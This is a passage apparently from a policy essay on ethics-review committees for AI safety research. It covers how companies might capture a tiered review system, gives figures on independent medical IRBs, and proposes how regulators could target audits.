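Safety researchers may also want to investigate their own employer or a company whose models they are testing. One ethnographer told Wynn that a committee had demanded written permission from chief executives and supervisors before a study of their institution. At an AI company, a similar demand could let managers block a test because its results might embarrass them. Committees should consider risks to people and security, but not damage to the company's reputation.

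### How companies could capture the system

Companies could weaken a tiered system without openly breaking its rules. They could lobby for narrow questions on the form, divide a risky project into several harmless-looking parts, or reward screeners for keeping projects in tier 1. Large companies might also support a demanding tier 3, because they could handle the paperwork more easily than small competitors.

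In medical research, responsibility for review has shifted quickly to independent IRBs, which are not part of the institutions doing or sponsoring the research. According to GAO, they reviewed 25% of the research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Meanwhile, the number of these boards fell as they merged, partly because of private equity investment. The Food and Drug Administration later found that independent IRBs reviewed about half the clinical research it regulated but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. The agency now plans to inspect each of them at least once every five years.

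These figures show that inspectors can spend most of their time away from the reviewers who handle the most work, but not that independent boards were lax or controlled by their clients. A regulator of AI review should choose which boards and tier 1 projects to audit, paying particular attention to boards with many projects. It should also publish how many projects each company puts in each tier. If one company put 99% of its projects in tier 1 and a similar company put only 70% there, the auditors should check the first company's forms before anyone else's.
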